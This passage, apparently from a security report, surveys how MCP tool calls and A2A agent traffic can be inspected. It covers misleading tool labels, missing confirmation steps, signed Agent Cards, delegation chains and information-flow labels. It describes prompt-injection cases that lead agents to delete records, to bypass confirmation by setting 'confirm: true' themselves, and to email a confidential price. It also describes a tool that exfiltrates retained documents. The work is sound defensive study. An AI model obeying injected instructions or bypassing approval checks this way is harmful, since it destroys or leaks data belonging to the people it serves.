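| No hint at all | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| `destructiveHint` set, but the tool is labelled read-only | 52.8% | 26.0% |
| `destructiveHint` set and applicable | 12.9% | 11.7% |
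| Labelled destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

`destructiveHint` was present on 65.8% of all tools but applied to only 12.9%, because most of the tools that set it were also labelled read-only. The share it applied to stays low with or without the largest publisher, so this is the most solid result in the census.

An inspector that applied the cautious defaults would treat the tools in the first row as destructive. Those make up nearly half of all tools outside the largest publisher's servers, and many of them presumably only look something up. The census covers only remote servers. Its requests were anonymous, so a logged-in customer might get a different list of tools.

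### Descriptions and code

The census recorded what servers declare but did not check whether it was true. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked the accuracy of the plain-language descriptions that a model reads when it chooses a tool. The study used 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers, which earlier researchers had collected from several MCP marketplaces.

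Their program, DCIChecker, first gathers a tool's name, input schema and description. It then collects the code behind the tool, following calls into helper functions up to three levels deep. It gives all of this to a language model, asking in one prompt whether the description and the code are consistent and in another whether they are inconsistent. If the answers conflict, a third prompt asks the model to weigh the two explanations and decide.

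DCIChecker found a mismatch in 1,907 tools. That is 9.93% of all the tools, or 11.20% of the 17,030 that had a description to check. At least one mismatch turned up on 35% of the servers. Some examples bear directly on inspection:

- A tool for placing orders on a cryptocurrency exchange promised a confirmation prompt that required the user's explicit approval. The code submitted the order immediately.
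- A tool that offered to run SQL queries "safely" on a salaries database ran any SQL statement and committed the changes.
- A tool for converting "local" PDF files uploaded them to an outside service.

The study defined mismatches broadly, including descriptions that are too vague, and did not examine annotations, so the 9.93% is not the rate of false read-only labels. The most common problem, at 35.4% of cases, was a description that promised features the code lacked. Undeclared side effects, such as hidden changes or data transfers, were the main problem in 24.8% of cases, or about 470 tools (2.5% of the full set).

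To test the checker, the researchers examined 400 of its verdicts by hand, half "consistent" and half "inconsistent". They found 8 false alarms and 5 missed mismatches, and report that the checker catches 97.46% of mismatches. That figure applies only to the balanced sample. In the full data, the checker labeled 15,123 tools consistent. If 2.5% of those verdicts were wrong, as in the sample, it missed about 380 mismatches. It would then have caught closer to 83% of mismatches, and about 13% of the tools with descriptions would have one. This estimate is rough because it rests on five errors, but it suggests that the published mismatch rate is a little low.

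The wording of the question also made a large difference. When asked only whether the two were consistent, the model found 47% of the mismatches in the hand-checked sample. When asked whether they were inconsistent, it found all of them, but about a fifth of the mismatches it reported were false. Anyone who uses a language model to vet tools should ask both ways.

### Confirmation by servers and hosts

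Even a truthful label protects nobody unless some component acts on it, usually by asking a person. The host can ask before it forwards the call. If the host supports it, the server can also reply to the call with a question for the user, which is known in MCP as elicitation.

In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) read source code to measure how often either side asks for confirmation. They define a tool as destructive if some call to it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. This definition is much broader than that of `destructiveHint` and includes the email tool and any command shell.

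The server-side sample consisted of the 200 most popular of 17,554 public code repositories in the official registry, plus 800 others chosen at random. A rule-based program flagged tools that looked destructive. Two language models then independently classified 366 of the flagged tools, with a third to settle disagreements, and judged 269 destructive. Two people who checked 60 of the tools agreed with the models on the type of confirmation for 58. They disagreed with the models more often about which tools were destructive, always because the models had counted an action that the people considered reversible or harmless.

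The program missed most destructive tools, so the researchers also listed every tool in 40 of the repositories and corrected their estimates. Of the 1,519 tools in those repositories, 319 (21%) were destructive. The census found a destructive label on only 3.1% of tools. The samples and definitions differ, but the gap is a reason not to treat a missing label as a sign of safety.

An estimated 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation (95% confidence interval, 82% to 95%). About 70% have neither a confirmation step nor a destructive label, and 20% have only the label. Another 8.9% have a check that the model can satisfy by itself, for example by setting a `confirm` argument to true, and fewer than 1% require confirmation from a person.

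Servers that do use elicitation often let an action proceed without the user's confirmation. The researchers found 168 tools that prompt for confirmation by default before a destructive action. If the host cannot show the prompt, 30 of them run the action anyway, 100 accept a flag from the model instead, and only 38 block the action. One server for mapping software skips its own confirmation by default because its developers expect the host to handle it.

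That expectation is usually wrong. Yao and colleagues traced an ordinary tool call through 41 popular open-source hosts and found that 32 had no approval step in a default setup. Those 32 were 16 of the 25 applications, including Cline, Goose and n8n, and all 16 software development kits (SDKs), which programmers use to build their own agents. Most of the SDKs leave approval to those programmers by design and offer an option or a hook for it. Of the remaining nine hosts, seven prompt before ordinary calls, Codex CLI decides from the annotations, and Qwen Code uses a language model as a classifier. In the 39 hosts other than Codex CLI and Qwen Code, `destructiveHint` made no difference to an ordinary call.

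### What more prompts would achieve

The next step was to pair each of the 269 destructive tools with each host and work out whether a person would have to approve the call. With the 25 applications, no approval was necessary in 60.7% of the pairs. Seven closed-source applications, which the researchers assessed from documentation, would lower this to 47.5%. They then recalculated the result for three possible changes:

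| Change, for the 25 applications | Destructive tool runs without approval | Server refuses the call | User must approve a harmless tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host shows elicitation questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless a label marks the tool read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses if it cannot ask a person | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

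Better support for elicitation would achieve little, because most destructive tools never request confirmation. Prompting for every tool without a safe label, as MCP's defaults imply, would close most of the gap. It would also make users approve more tools that the program had flagged as possibly destructive but the models judged harmless. The share of pairs in which the user has to approve such a tool would rise from 32.5% to 82.6% (last column). The study records whether a prompt exists, but not whether anyone reads it. It also gives every pair equal weight, regardless of how many users the application has.

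The remaining 5.4% consists of destructive tools that have a safe label and no confirmation of their own. Since the host's behaviour no longer matters in this scenario, the figure approximates the share of flagged destructive tools with a safe label. Some of those labels may be accurate, given the narrower meaning of `destructiveHint`. For all 41 hosts, the figure rises to at least 10.6% when the estimate includes the tools that the program missed. Yao and colleagues point out that a host could catch some of these tools by skipping the prompt only for tools labelled read-only, though this would add still more prompts.

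In live tests with no person approving actions, five low-cost models running through four SDKs encountered an injected instruction to delete a note on the researchers' own test server. One model never obeyed, and the other four deleted the note in 479 of 960 runs. All 180 attempted deletions succeeded when the server only labeled the tool as destructive. When the server required a confirmation argument, 299 of 344 attempts succeeded because the model supplied the argument itself. More capable models may resist better, but an inspector should never treat `confirm: true` in a request as evidence of human approval.

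A gateway could apply the same prompting rule for all the hosts behind it, including those with no approval step. It would need its own way to reach a person, such as an approval page or a chat message, because 26 of the 32 hosts without an approval step don't show elicitation questions by default. A gateway also cannot detect whether a host has already requested approval, so some users would have to approve the same call twice. Yao and colleagues suggest that MCP let hosts declare that they obtain human approval. A gateway could use such a declaration from hosts that the organisation manages, but it couldn't verify one from any other host.

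### Proposals for richer labels

More precise labels might reduce needless prompts. The March 2026 blog post listed five open proposals, including a hint for tools that handle secrets and a set of trust and sensitivity labels from GitHub and OpenAI. The Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, from April, set up a group to consider these ideas together, though the group can only make recommendations. One of the group's drafts concerns checks before a call, and the group is also discussing labels that can change between calls. Such a label could in principle separate `SELECT` from `DELETE`, which a fixed one can't.

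In late November 2026, the Model Context Protocol project's index listed none of these proposals as accepted or final. Richer behaviour labels are also not among the priorities in the project's roadmap, updated that month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Proposals outside the priority areas wait longer for review and must meet a higher standard. The next specification is due on 30 March 2027, and every proposal in it must be final two and a half months earlier, in mid-January, according to the Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026). Richer labels are therefore unlikely to arrive before the following release, in September 2027.

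Organisations that run both the server and the inspector don't have to wait. They can put private labels in a tool definition's `_meta` field, and other clients will ignore those labels.

### A reviewed catalogue

For everything else, the inspector needs its own record of what each tool does. Someone in the organisation reviews a tool before agents may use it and writes down the result, and the inspector follows that entry instead of the server's label. With invented labels and findings, part of a catalogue might look like this:

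| Tool | Server's label | Reviewer's finding | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get_weather` | Read-only | Only looks up a forecast | Allow |
| `sync_contacts` | None | Deletes contacts missing from the other address book | Hold for approval |
| `send_email` | Not destructive | Nobody can recall a message | Hold if the recipient is outside the company |
| `execute_sql` | Destructive | Depends on the query | Parse the query, and use a read-only role |
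| `upload_file` | Not destructive | Can send data to any account | Allow only the company's account |

The server's label would have given the right rule only for `get_weather`. If a tool is missing from the catalogue, the inspector either refuses it or applies the cautious defaults.

The work is manageable because an organisation reviews only the servers it approves, and the median server in the census offered 11 tools. Shi and colleagues also found that 183 servers, about 8% of the total, accounted for 60% of the mismatches. A reviewer who finds one misleading description should therefore check the server's other tools more closely.

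Reviewers can read the code of a server that the organisation runs itself. General security scanners are a poor substitute for this purpose. Agent Scan, the better of the two MCP scanners that Shi and colleagues tried, flagged 50 of 197 confirmed mismatches, though it wasn't designed to find them. For a remote server run by another company, the reviewer usually has only the documentation and a test account. Testing shows only the effects of the calls that the reviewer thinks to make. For example, calling `sync_contacts` on dummy data would reveal the deletions only if the data included a contact missing from the other address book.

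The inspector should file each entry under both the server's address and the tool's name. The Model Context Protocol specification notes that two servers may both offer a tool named `search`, and that the names servers give themselves may not be unique.

### Pinned definitions

A review covers a tool only as it was when reviewed. To detect later changes, the inspector can pin the tool's definition by putting its fields in a fixed order, computing a cryptographic fingerprint of the result, and storing the fingerprint with the catalogue entry. Whenever a new tool list arrives, the inspector recomputes the fingerprints and compares them with the stored ones. It should fingerprint each tool separately, because the full list may vary with the caller's permissions.

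The fingerprint should cover the description, the input schema and the annotations. The inspector should hold calls when any of them changes, even if the new annotation is stricter. When `readOnlyHint` goes from true to false, the server's developers have probably added a way to change data, and a rule that still allows every call is out of date.

Pinning a tool's definition does not cover the code behind it. An outside company that runs the server can rewrite `get_weather` to store every location it receives without changing the definition, the fingerprint or the requests. If an organisation runs the server itself, it can also pin the program's version and review each update before installing it. For a server run by an outside company, the organisation has to decide in advance which data its agents may send and give the server's account no more access than the tool needs.

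## What does traffic between agents add to the problem?

A reviewer can catalogue an MCP tool because it has a name and usually a description and an input schema. Another company's agent gives the reviewer much less to record, because a caller using the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) can send it a sentence in ordinary English, and the agent then picks its own tools without the caller seeing which ones.

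### Cards, messages, tasks and artifacts

Google released A2A in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation two months later. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, dates version 1.0 to 12 March 2026 and reports that the project joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation in August. IBM's similar Agent Communication Protocol had merged into A2A a year earlier, so inspectors have one fewer format to support.

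The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls the agent that makes a request the client and the agent that does the work the remote agent. The two exchange four main kinds of object:

- An Agent Card is a JSON file that describes the remote agent, lists its skills, and gives its addresses and login requirements.
- A message is one communication in either direction. It consists of parts, and each part holds text, a file, a link to a file, or structured data.
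- A task is a unit of work with an ID and a current state.
- An artifact is an output of a task, such as a report, and also consists of parts.

By design, the client doesn't learn which model the remote agent runs, which tools it has or how it plans the work. Ghumare expects most remote agents to call MCP servers to do the work, but those calls happen on the remote side.

### One task from discovery to result

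Suppose a company's purchasing agent has to tidy up the company's account with a supplier, and the supplier has an agent of its own. With invented names, the exchange might run like this:

1. The purchasing agent fetches the supplier's Agent Card from the standard path, `https://agent.supplier.example/.well-known/agent-card.json`.
2. It selects the first address on the card whose format it supports and obtains an access token by the login method on the card.
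3. It sends its request as a message.
4. The supplier's agent creates a task and returns the task's ID, along with a context ID that groups related tasks into one conversation.
5. The task's state changes from `TASK_STATE_SUBMITTED` to `TASK_STATE_WORKING`. If the supplier's agent has a question, it changes the state to `TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED`, and the purchasing agent answers in a message with the same task ID.
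6. The supplier's agent returns an artifact and sets the state to `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED`. A task can also end as failed, canceled or rejected, and after that it accepts no further messages.

After decryption, the request in step 3 might look like this:

```http
POST /a2a/v1 HTTP/1.1
Host: agent.supplier.example
A2A-Version: 1.0

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 12, "method": "SendMessage",
 "params": {
   "message": {"messageId": "msg-501",
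               "role": "ROLE_USER",
               "parts": [{"text": "Please clear the old orders."}]},
   "configuration": {
     "returnImmediately": true,
     "taskPushNotificationConfig": {
       "url": "https://hooks.buyer.example/a2a/7f3c",
       "authentication": {"scheme": "Bearer",
                          "credentials": "..."}}}}}
```

An inspector learns as little from `SendMessage` as from `tools/call`, and `SendMessage` isn't followed by a tool name. The core message format also has no field for the skill the client wants to use, so an inspector can't enforce a list of permitted skills from the standard fields. `ROLE_USER` marks every message from a client to a remote agent, so it isn't evidence that a person wrote the message.

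### Several formats and two versions

The example uses JSON-RPC, one of A2A's three standard formats, or bindings. In this binding the method appears only in the body, because A2A has no counterpart to MCP's `Mcp-Method` header. The HTTP+JSON binding puts the operation in the path, as in `POST /message:send` or `GET /tasks/{id}`. This restores the distinction between GET and POST, but only for A2A's own operations. A GET reads a task's status, but a message requesting a price list uses the same POST method and path as one requesting a deletion.

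The third binding is gRPC, a system for calls between programs. It encodes messages in a binary format that identifies fields by number, so the inspector needs A2A's definition file to tell what each field is. Developers can also define their own bindings. The specification requires an agent's bindings to offer the same functions, so an organisation loses no features if it allows only the bindings its inspector can parse.

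Version 1.0 also broke parsers written for version 0.3. As Ghumare explains, the method `message/send` became `SendMessage`, the state `working` became `TASK_STATE_WORKING`, and the `kind` field that identified each part's type disappeared. An inspection rule that looks for `message/send` will never match a version 1.0 request. MuleSoft documents a gateway policy that extracts an access token from the structured data in an A2A message, and the example in that documentation still uses the old format.

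Both versions will coexist for some time, since the official JavaScript library reached 1.0 only in July 2026 and an agent can offer both at the same address. A request with no version counts as 0.3. Clients may put the version in the web address instead of the header, so an inspector should check both places and refuse the request if the two versions differ.

Extensions to A2A add more fields for an inspector to interpret. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) lists protocols for payments, commerce and user interfaces that build on A2A's extension mechanism. Clients can name the extensions they use in a header, which lets an inspector refuse unfamiliar ones. To inspect a payment extension, however, it still needs a parser for that extension and rules about payments.

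### What does "clear the old orders" mean?

Once the inspector has parsed the purchasing agent's message, it has the sentence "Please clear the old orders." The supplier's agent could act on it in at least three ways:

| Reading | Possible tool call at the supplier | Result for the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | `archive_orders` | Completed orders leave the active list, and the supplier can restore them |
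| Cancel | `cancel_orders` | Overdue goods never arrive, and the supplier may sell them to someone else |
| Delete | `delete_orders` | The records disappear, including any that the buyer needs for its accounts |

"Old" is unclear too, since it could mean completed, overdue or placed before some date. In the SQL example, a parser could at least establish that `DELETE FROM users` was a deletion, but no parser can establish whether this message calls for one.

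An inspector can use a language model to estimate what the purchasing agent meant, but the agent's instructions may be in an earlier conversation that the message doesn't include. The inspector also needs to predict what the supplier's agent will do, which depends on a model, a prompt and tools that the inspector cannot examine. The inspector's model is also exposed to prompt injection, because an attacker may have influenced the text it reads.

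The buyer's inspector should therefore judge an ambiguous request by its most harmful plausible reading. Here that is deletion, so the inspector should reject the message and return an error requiring the purchasing agent to name the operation and the order numbers. This adds little delay, because an agent can rewrite a sentence in seconds.

The supplier is better placed to prevent a mistake. An inspector between its agent and its order system receives the actual tool call, with a tool name and order numbers, and can hold a `delete_orders` call for approval. The supplier's agent can also pause the task and ask which of the three the buyer wants. But the buyer can't enforce either precaution.

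Companies that trade regularly can avoid much of the ambiguity by agreeing on structured requests, such as:

```json
{"data": {"action": "archive",
          "orders": ["PO-1182", "PO-1190"]}}
```

*Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every message exchanged between nuclear reactor designers and the US regulator declare a type from an agreed vocabulary. A router or access filter could then determine the required action "by reading those fields directly". The paper describes this as a property of A2A in general, but that is an overstatement, since the core protocol accepts a single line of text.

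A structured request makes the buyer's meaning clear, but the supplier's agent could still call the wrong tool. This is less likely if ordinary code, rather than a language model, maps `archive` to the archive function. The inspector should refuse a structured request that comes with free text, because the text might contradict it. It also can't assume that structured data will always be in a `data` part. In one of the specification's examples, an agent returns a list of support tickets as JSON inside a text part.

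### Results that arrive later

A task may last for days. The client can follow it by asking for its status at intervals (polling), keeping a stream open, or supplying a webhook, a web address to which the remote agent sends updates.

A2A streams are harder to inspect than MCP tool results, which arrive as one complete message. An A2A artifact may arrive in pieces, with fields that indicate whether the client should append each piece and which piece is the last. To check a document as a whole, the inspector has to hold the pieces until the last one arrives.

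Webhooks reverse the direction of the connection. When the supplier's agent reports that the orders are clear, it opens a new connection to `hooks.buyer.example`. The buyer's stateful firewall has no entry for this connection in its state table, so an administrator has to permit it with an inbound rule. An inspector that covers only outbound traffic will miss the report. The report is JSON over HTTP even if the rest of the exchange used gRPC, so the inspector may also need a second parser.

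The buyer's inspector then has to match the update to a task. The purchasing agent set `returnImmediately` to true in its request. Without that setting, Ghumare warns, the call does not return until the task finishes or pauses. Webhook updates can be sent before the call returns, so one could reach the buyer before its agent or inspector knew the task's ID. A separate webhook address or token for each task solves this, because the inspector can record that address or token when the request goes out.

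The supplier's problem is that a stranger's message determines where its agent will connect. The protocol's guidance is to refuse private address ranges such as 10.0.0.0/8, which protects machines on the supplier's internal network. A public address could still belong to anyone, so the supplier's inspector should allow only domains that the customer has registered in advance. The request also contains the webhook's credentials, which inspectors should keep out of their logs.

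Background work is also harder to stop. Under the current MCP revision, closing a reply stream cancels the request, but an A2A task continues after its stream closes, so an inspector that detects a problem partway through has to arrange a `CancelTask` request. The A2A specification does not guarantee that this will work, and cancellation does not restore orders the agent has already deleted. The remote agent also does not have to keep every message in the task's history, so the inspector must keep its own record while the task is open.

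### What does a signed Agent Card prove?

The Agent Card determines where the client sends its requests, and the card's text may enter the client's model. Ghumare cites two attacks described by the security company Palo Alto Networks. One copies a trusted card and changes only the address. The other hides a prompt injection in a card's descriptions or example prompts.

A signature protects against the changed address if the client checks the signature. The publisher removes the signature field and certain default values, puts the rest of the card in a standard order, and signs the result with a private key. The client or inspector prepares the card the same way and checks the signature with the matching public key. Any change to the card makes the check fail. Signing is optional, so an organisation has to decide whether to refuse unsigned cards.

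The check is reliable only if the public key comes from a trustworthy source. A card may include a link to the key, in a field called `jku`. If the inspector trusts any link it finds there, an impostor can sign a false card and link to their own key. *A2ABreak*, a security analysis of the A2A specification by Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026), recommends taking keys only from sources that the organisation has configured in advance.

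A valid signature from a known key shows who published the card and that nobody has altered it, but the publisher may still have misdescribed the agent's skills. Lotfi and colleagues describe an agent that advertises expertise in a sensitive field, receives confidential data, and returns made-up results without breaking any rule of the protocol.

Skills also provide less information than MCP tools, because they have names, descriptions and tags but no input schema or equivalent of `destructiveHint`. The inspector can pin a card as it would a tool definition, but it should pin the public card separately from the extended card, a fuller version that some agents provide after login.

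### Authority along a chain of agents

Suppose the supplier's agent passes part of the job to a warehouse company's agent. A2A handles identity separately on each connection. The warehouse agent can authenticate the supplier's agent, but A2A has no standard field showing that the request began with a junior buyer at another company, who may have no authority to cancel orders.

Even on a single connection, a credential may reveal little about what its holder should be doing. In *Package lf.a2a.v1*, Google Cloud's reference for its A2A service, the operations for cancelling a task and registering a webhook accept the same two OAuth scopes, the labels that define a token's permissions.

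Lotfi and colleagues found that requests for permission lose the same information on the way back. If the warehouse agent needs access to another system, it sets its task to `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED`. The supplier's agent may do the same with its own task, and so on until the request reaches a person. That person sees a request from their own agent, with no standard field showing which agent needs the access. If the credential travels back along the chain, any agent on the way can keep a copy.

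The specification therefore recommends delivering credentials directly to the agent that needs them. This is safer, but the approval may then bypass the inspector, and a paused task can resume without any A2A message that shows who approved it. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) quotes a rule from the current A2A draft that agents must not treat the paused state as authorization. Inspectors should likewise not assume that a task was authorized just because it resumed.

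Delegation can also undermine rules about MCP tools. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026) relays a warning that a compromised agent can use A2A to reach another agent's tools. If a company denies `delete_orders` to its purchasing agent but lets that agent message an order-management agent that has the tool, the purchasing agent can ask for the deletion. The company's rules must therefore cover which agents may delegate to which others.

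### How strong is the evidence on A2A security?

Lotfi and colleagues used language models to turn version 1.0.0 of the specification into 929 formal statements, and then into a model of the protocol with 37 states and 76 transitions. They searched this model for sequences that violate one of the protocol's own security goals even when every participant follows every rule and turns on every optional safeguard. The search produced 17 candidates, and an automated check accepted 16. The researchers reviewed those 16 by hand, confirming 11, rejecting 4 and finding 1 duplicate.

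That gives a precision of 11/15, or 73.3%. They also report an F1 score of 84.6%. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, the share of real weaknesses found. With this precision, the reported score requires a recall of 100%. But no independent list of A2A's weaknesses exists, so the recall can cover only the tool's own candidates, and the score doesn't measure how many weaknesses the search missed.

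One of the 11 weaknesses is that the protocol does not assign an owner to a context ID. Any authenticated client that knows the ID of another client's conversation could start a task in that conversation and receive answers that draw on it. The supplier's inspector can prevent this by recording which client first used each ID and blocking other clients from using it, except in conversations that several clients legitimately share.

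This analysis covered a specification, not running agents, and a careful developer could close that gap in the agent itself. Earlier work was less detailed. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) compared MCP, A2A and two other protocols, but according to Lotfi and colleagues it relied on existing literature. They also cite a 2025 study by Louck and colleagues on the lifetime of access tokens. These studies concern protocol design and do not measure how often an inspector would confuse a request to archive with a request to delete.

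### Fixed checks and interpretation

An inspector can still enforce a good deal with fixed rules, which give the same answer every time:

- **Parties.** Does the client's credential belong to an approved agent, and does the server's certificate match the approved address?
- **Card.** Is the signature valid under a stored key, and has the card changed since its review?
- **Identifiers.** Do the task and context belong to this client, and is the task still open?
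- **Content type.** Is each part of a permitted kind, and do a file's bytes match its declared type?
- **Size.** Are the message, each part and the total of a streamed artifact within their limits?
- **Linked addresses.** Do file links and webhooks lead to approved domains?

A file link needs particular care because the file travels over a separate connection. The inspector could download the file and check it, but the server might later give the recipient a different one. Requiring the file inside the message prevents this, but makes the file about a third larger in the JSON formats, which encode it in Base64.

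Fixed rules can't determine what an agent is requesting in plain language, whether the recipient needs the data sent with the request, whether a reply contains a prompt injection, or whether the result matches the request. Answering these questions requires a language model or a person. Applying the fixed rules first makes sense because they should block a message to an unapproved company, however harmless its text appears.

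| | MCP (revision 2026-07-28) | A2A (version 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Format | JSON-RPC | JSON-RPC, HTTP+JSON, gRPC or a custom binding |
| Requested operation | Tool name, in the body and a header | May appear only in ordinary language |
| Arguments | JSON that the inspector can check against the tool's schema | Text, files, links or structured data, with no schema in the core protocol |
| Description of behaviour | Tool description and optional hints such as `destructiveHint` | Skill names, descriptions and tags |
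| Tools that do the work | The client names the tool, but the code behind it is hidden | The remote agent chooses its tools out of sight |
| Delivery of the result | In the reply to the client's request | In the reply, a stream, a later poll or a new inbound connection |
| If the reply stream closes | The request is cancelled | The task continues |
| Identity along a chain | Each server can authenticate its own caller | Each agent can authenticate only the previous agent |

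## What must a policy know beyond the single message?

A request can be perfectly clear and still not contain enough information for an inspector to allow or refuse it. Suppose a company's sales assistant, an agent that can read files, browse the web and send email, makes this MCP call:

```json
{"name": "send_email",
 "arguments": {"to": "buyer@customer.example",
               "subject": "Price",
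               "body": "We can go down to 41 euros a unit."}}
```

In the morning, a sales manager opens a fresh session and tells the agent to email a buyer an offer of 41 euros. In the afternoon, the manager asks for notes on a coming negotiation with the same customer. The agent reads a private file that gives 41 euros as the lowest price the company will accept. It then opens the customer's website, where a prompt injection tells it to email that price to the buyer. The agent sends both emails with identical arguments, but the second one leaks the company's lowest price.

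A session here means one continuous run of an agent's work, including everything in the agent's context. It is different from the protocol session that MCP removed in July 2026.

| Fact | Morning | Afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Calling agent | Sales assistant | Sales assistant |
| User | Sales manager | Sales manager |
| Task | Send this offer | Prepare negotiation notes |
| Already read | The manager's request | The request, the price file and the customer's website |
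| Sensitivity of the figure | The manager chose to disclose it | Sales team only |
| Recipient | The customer's buyer | The customer's buyer |

Two emails containing the same sentence can differ in the agent's task, what the agent has read, and how sensitive the information is, but none of this appears in the call that sends the email. Holding every email to outsiders for approval would not help much, because the approver would see the same sentence in both cases.

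### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. In the afternoon session, the price file was the private data, the website was the untrusted content, and the email tool was the way to communicate with the outside. Removing any one of the three would have prevented this leak.

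One tool may supply more than one of the three. A tool that reads the user's email supplies both private data and untrusted content, because anyone can email the user. Willison also cites GitHub's MCP server, which could read both public issues written by strangers and private repositories, and could create pull requests that exposed what it had read.

The risk therefore depends on the whole session rather than on any single tool. `send_email` can't leak a file the agent has never read. The Model Context Protocol blog post on tool annotations makes the same point about `search_emails`, and notes that users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session. A catalogue of tools that were each reviewed separately will not reveal a dangerous combination.

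Willison advises avoiding the combination entirely. That is safe, but a sales assistant without files, web access or email would be of little use, and the agent had all three in the morning without doing harm. A less restrictive policy limits a session based on what it has already done. The blog post gives the example of a rule that blocks tools with outside contact once a session has accessed private data. Security engineers call data or a session "tainted" when it carries such a restriction.

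The trifecta covers only data theft. An injected instruction to delete records can do harm without private data or an outside recipient, so a policy also needs the controls on destructive writes.

### Which agent, for whom and for what task?

An agent can prove its identity with a client certificate, which it presents during the TLS handshake. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft NIST concept paper, includes SPIFFE as one option. SPIFFE is a framework that gives running programs cryptographic identities. But the certificate identifies only the program, so it doesn't show whether the agent has been manipulated. A proxy that terminates TLS has to check the agent's certificate and confirm the agent's identity to the server.

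A delegated OAuth token, a credential that lets a program act on someone's account without the password, usually identifies the user. The Model Context Protocol (2026) authorization rules require each server to check that a token was meant for it, and forbid servers to pass tokens through to other services. This limits how a stolen token can be used. However, a server then needs a different token to call another service, and that token may no longer identify the user. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* (2026), a vendor's review of the release candidate, lists agent identity, delegation and audit among the topics the specification still doesn't cover.

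Revocation may be slow compared with how fast an agent can act. Checking every token with the issuer takes time, so a server may cache the answer. Körbächer points out that if the server caches it for 60 seconds, a revoked token can keep working for up to 60 seconds.

The greater weakness is that the token shows only that the manager let the agent send email, not that the manager wanted this email. Both calls would carry an equally valid token.

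A capability limited to a task comes closer, because it permits only particular actions and the holder cannot forge or extend it. The morning's capability might allow the agent to send one email to this buyer, while the afternoon's might allow it only to read the price file, open the customer's website and save a note. The afternoon's email would then fail, whatever instructions the website contained.

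Someone has to work out those permissions before the agent reads anything untrusted. This is easy for a specific task such as "send this offer" but hard for an open-ended one such as "sort out whatever the customer needs". Booth and colleagues leave open how to set minimal permissions for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. If a model widens the permissions halfway through the task, a prompt injection may influence that decision too.

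### Rebuilding the session

An agent's work reaches an inspector as separate requests to read a file, fetch a page and send an email. The current MCP revision does not link these requests, so the inspector has to rebuild the history itself.

The most useful link is a trace identifier. Körbächer notes that the 2026 revision fixed the names of the `_meta` fields for W3C trace context, a standard for following one operation across several programs. If the host puts the same identifier in all three requests, the inspector can keep a record like this:

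| Call | Added to the session's record | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `read_file`, price file | Has read data for the sales team only | Allow |
| `fetch_page`, customer's website | Has read untrusted content | Allow |
| `send_email` to the buyer | Recipient is outside the sales team | Hold |

However, trace identifiers are a debugging aid that the host writes and may leave out. The host may also start a new trace for each user message, even though the model still has the price file in its context. A cautious inspector can instead use the certificate and token to treat everything one agent does for one user in a working day as a single session, but this would also hold a genuine offer that the manager made an hour after the negotiation notes.

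Some of the history never reaches the inspector. The host may have read the price file with a built-in tool or a local server, or it may carry data between sessions in long-term memory. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that saves a confidential forecast to memory and copies it into a report three days later. Unless the memory stores a label with the forecast, the later session appears to involve no confidential data.

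### Labels for data, and who receives it

Information-flow control, the field that deals with such labels, dates from the 1970s. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, finds that recent defences for agents increasingly draw on it. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) attaches the label to the data instead of the tool, so the label follows the data to its destination, and an ordinary upload command counts as sensitive whenever the file is sensitive.

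The labels can come from records that organisations already keep. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) takes them from document permissions, email sender fields and contact lists, so no model has to guess who owns a record.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses the set of permitted readers as the label. If Ana, Ben and Cleo may read one document, and Ben, Cleo and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cleo may read a text that draws on both. An agent may send data only if every recipient is a permitted reader (R ⊆ S, where R is the set of recipients and S is the set of permitted readers). In the afternoon, the permitted readers are the sales team and the recipient is the buyer, so the rule blocks the email. In the morning, the figure came from the manager's own message, which the paper treats as public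 by default, so the rule allows that email.

These labels are based on permissions, so if someone has opened the price file to the wrong people, its label will be wrong as well. Combined data can also be more sensitive than its parts. A hundred delivery dates, each harmless alone, may together reveal a customer's production plan, and intersecting their reader lists will not detect this.

An inspector can usually read the recipient from the tool call's arguments and look it up in a directory. But an outside address may be a mailing list with unknown members. The tool also receives any data the agent passes to it, and may keep that data.

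In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) tested a validly signed text-recognition tool whose hidden code kept documents from earlier calls and sent them in a later request to its approved service. MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that restricts where a tool may connect, blocked direct transfers to an unlisted machine in all three trials but missed the retained documents in all three. It worked as designed, but approving a destination does not mean that every item may be sent there. Labels applied call by call also fail here, because they assume that a tool's output depends only on the current call.

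Aun and colleagues address this by running each call in disposable copies of the tool, each holding only the data its destination may see. They detected no unauthorised disclosure in 153 attack runs. The organisation has to run the tool itself, so this approach can't protect data it sends to someone else's server.

### Off by default, with a check on every flow

Tran and colleagues combine most of these facts in one policy design. The agent has no access by default. For each task, a trusted authority, rather than the agent itself, issues capabilities that specify a destination, a type of data and a purpose.

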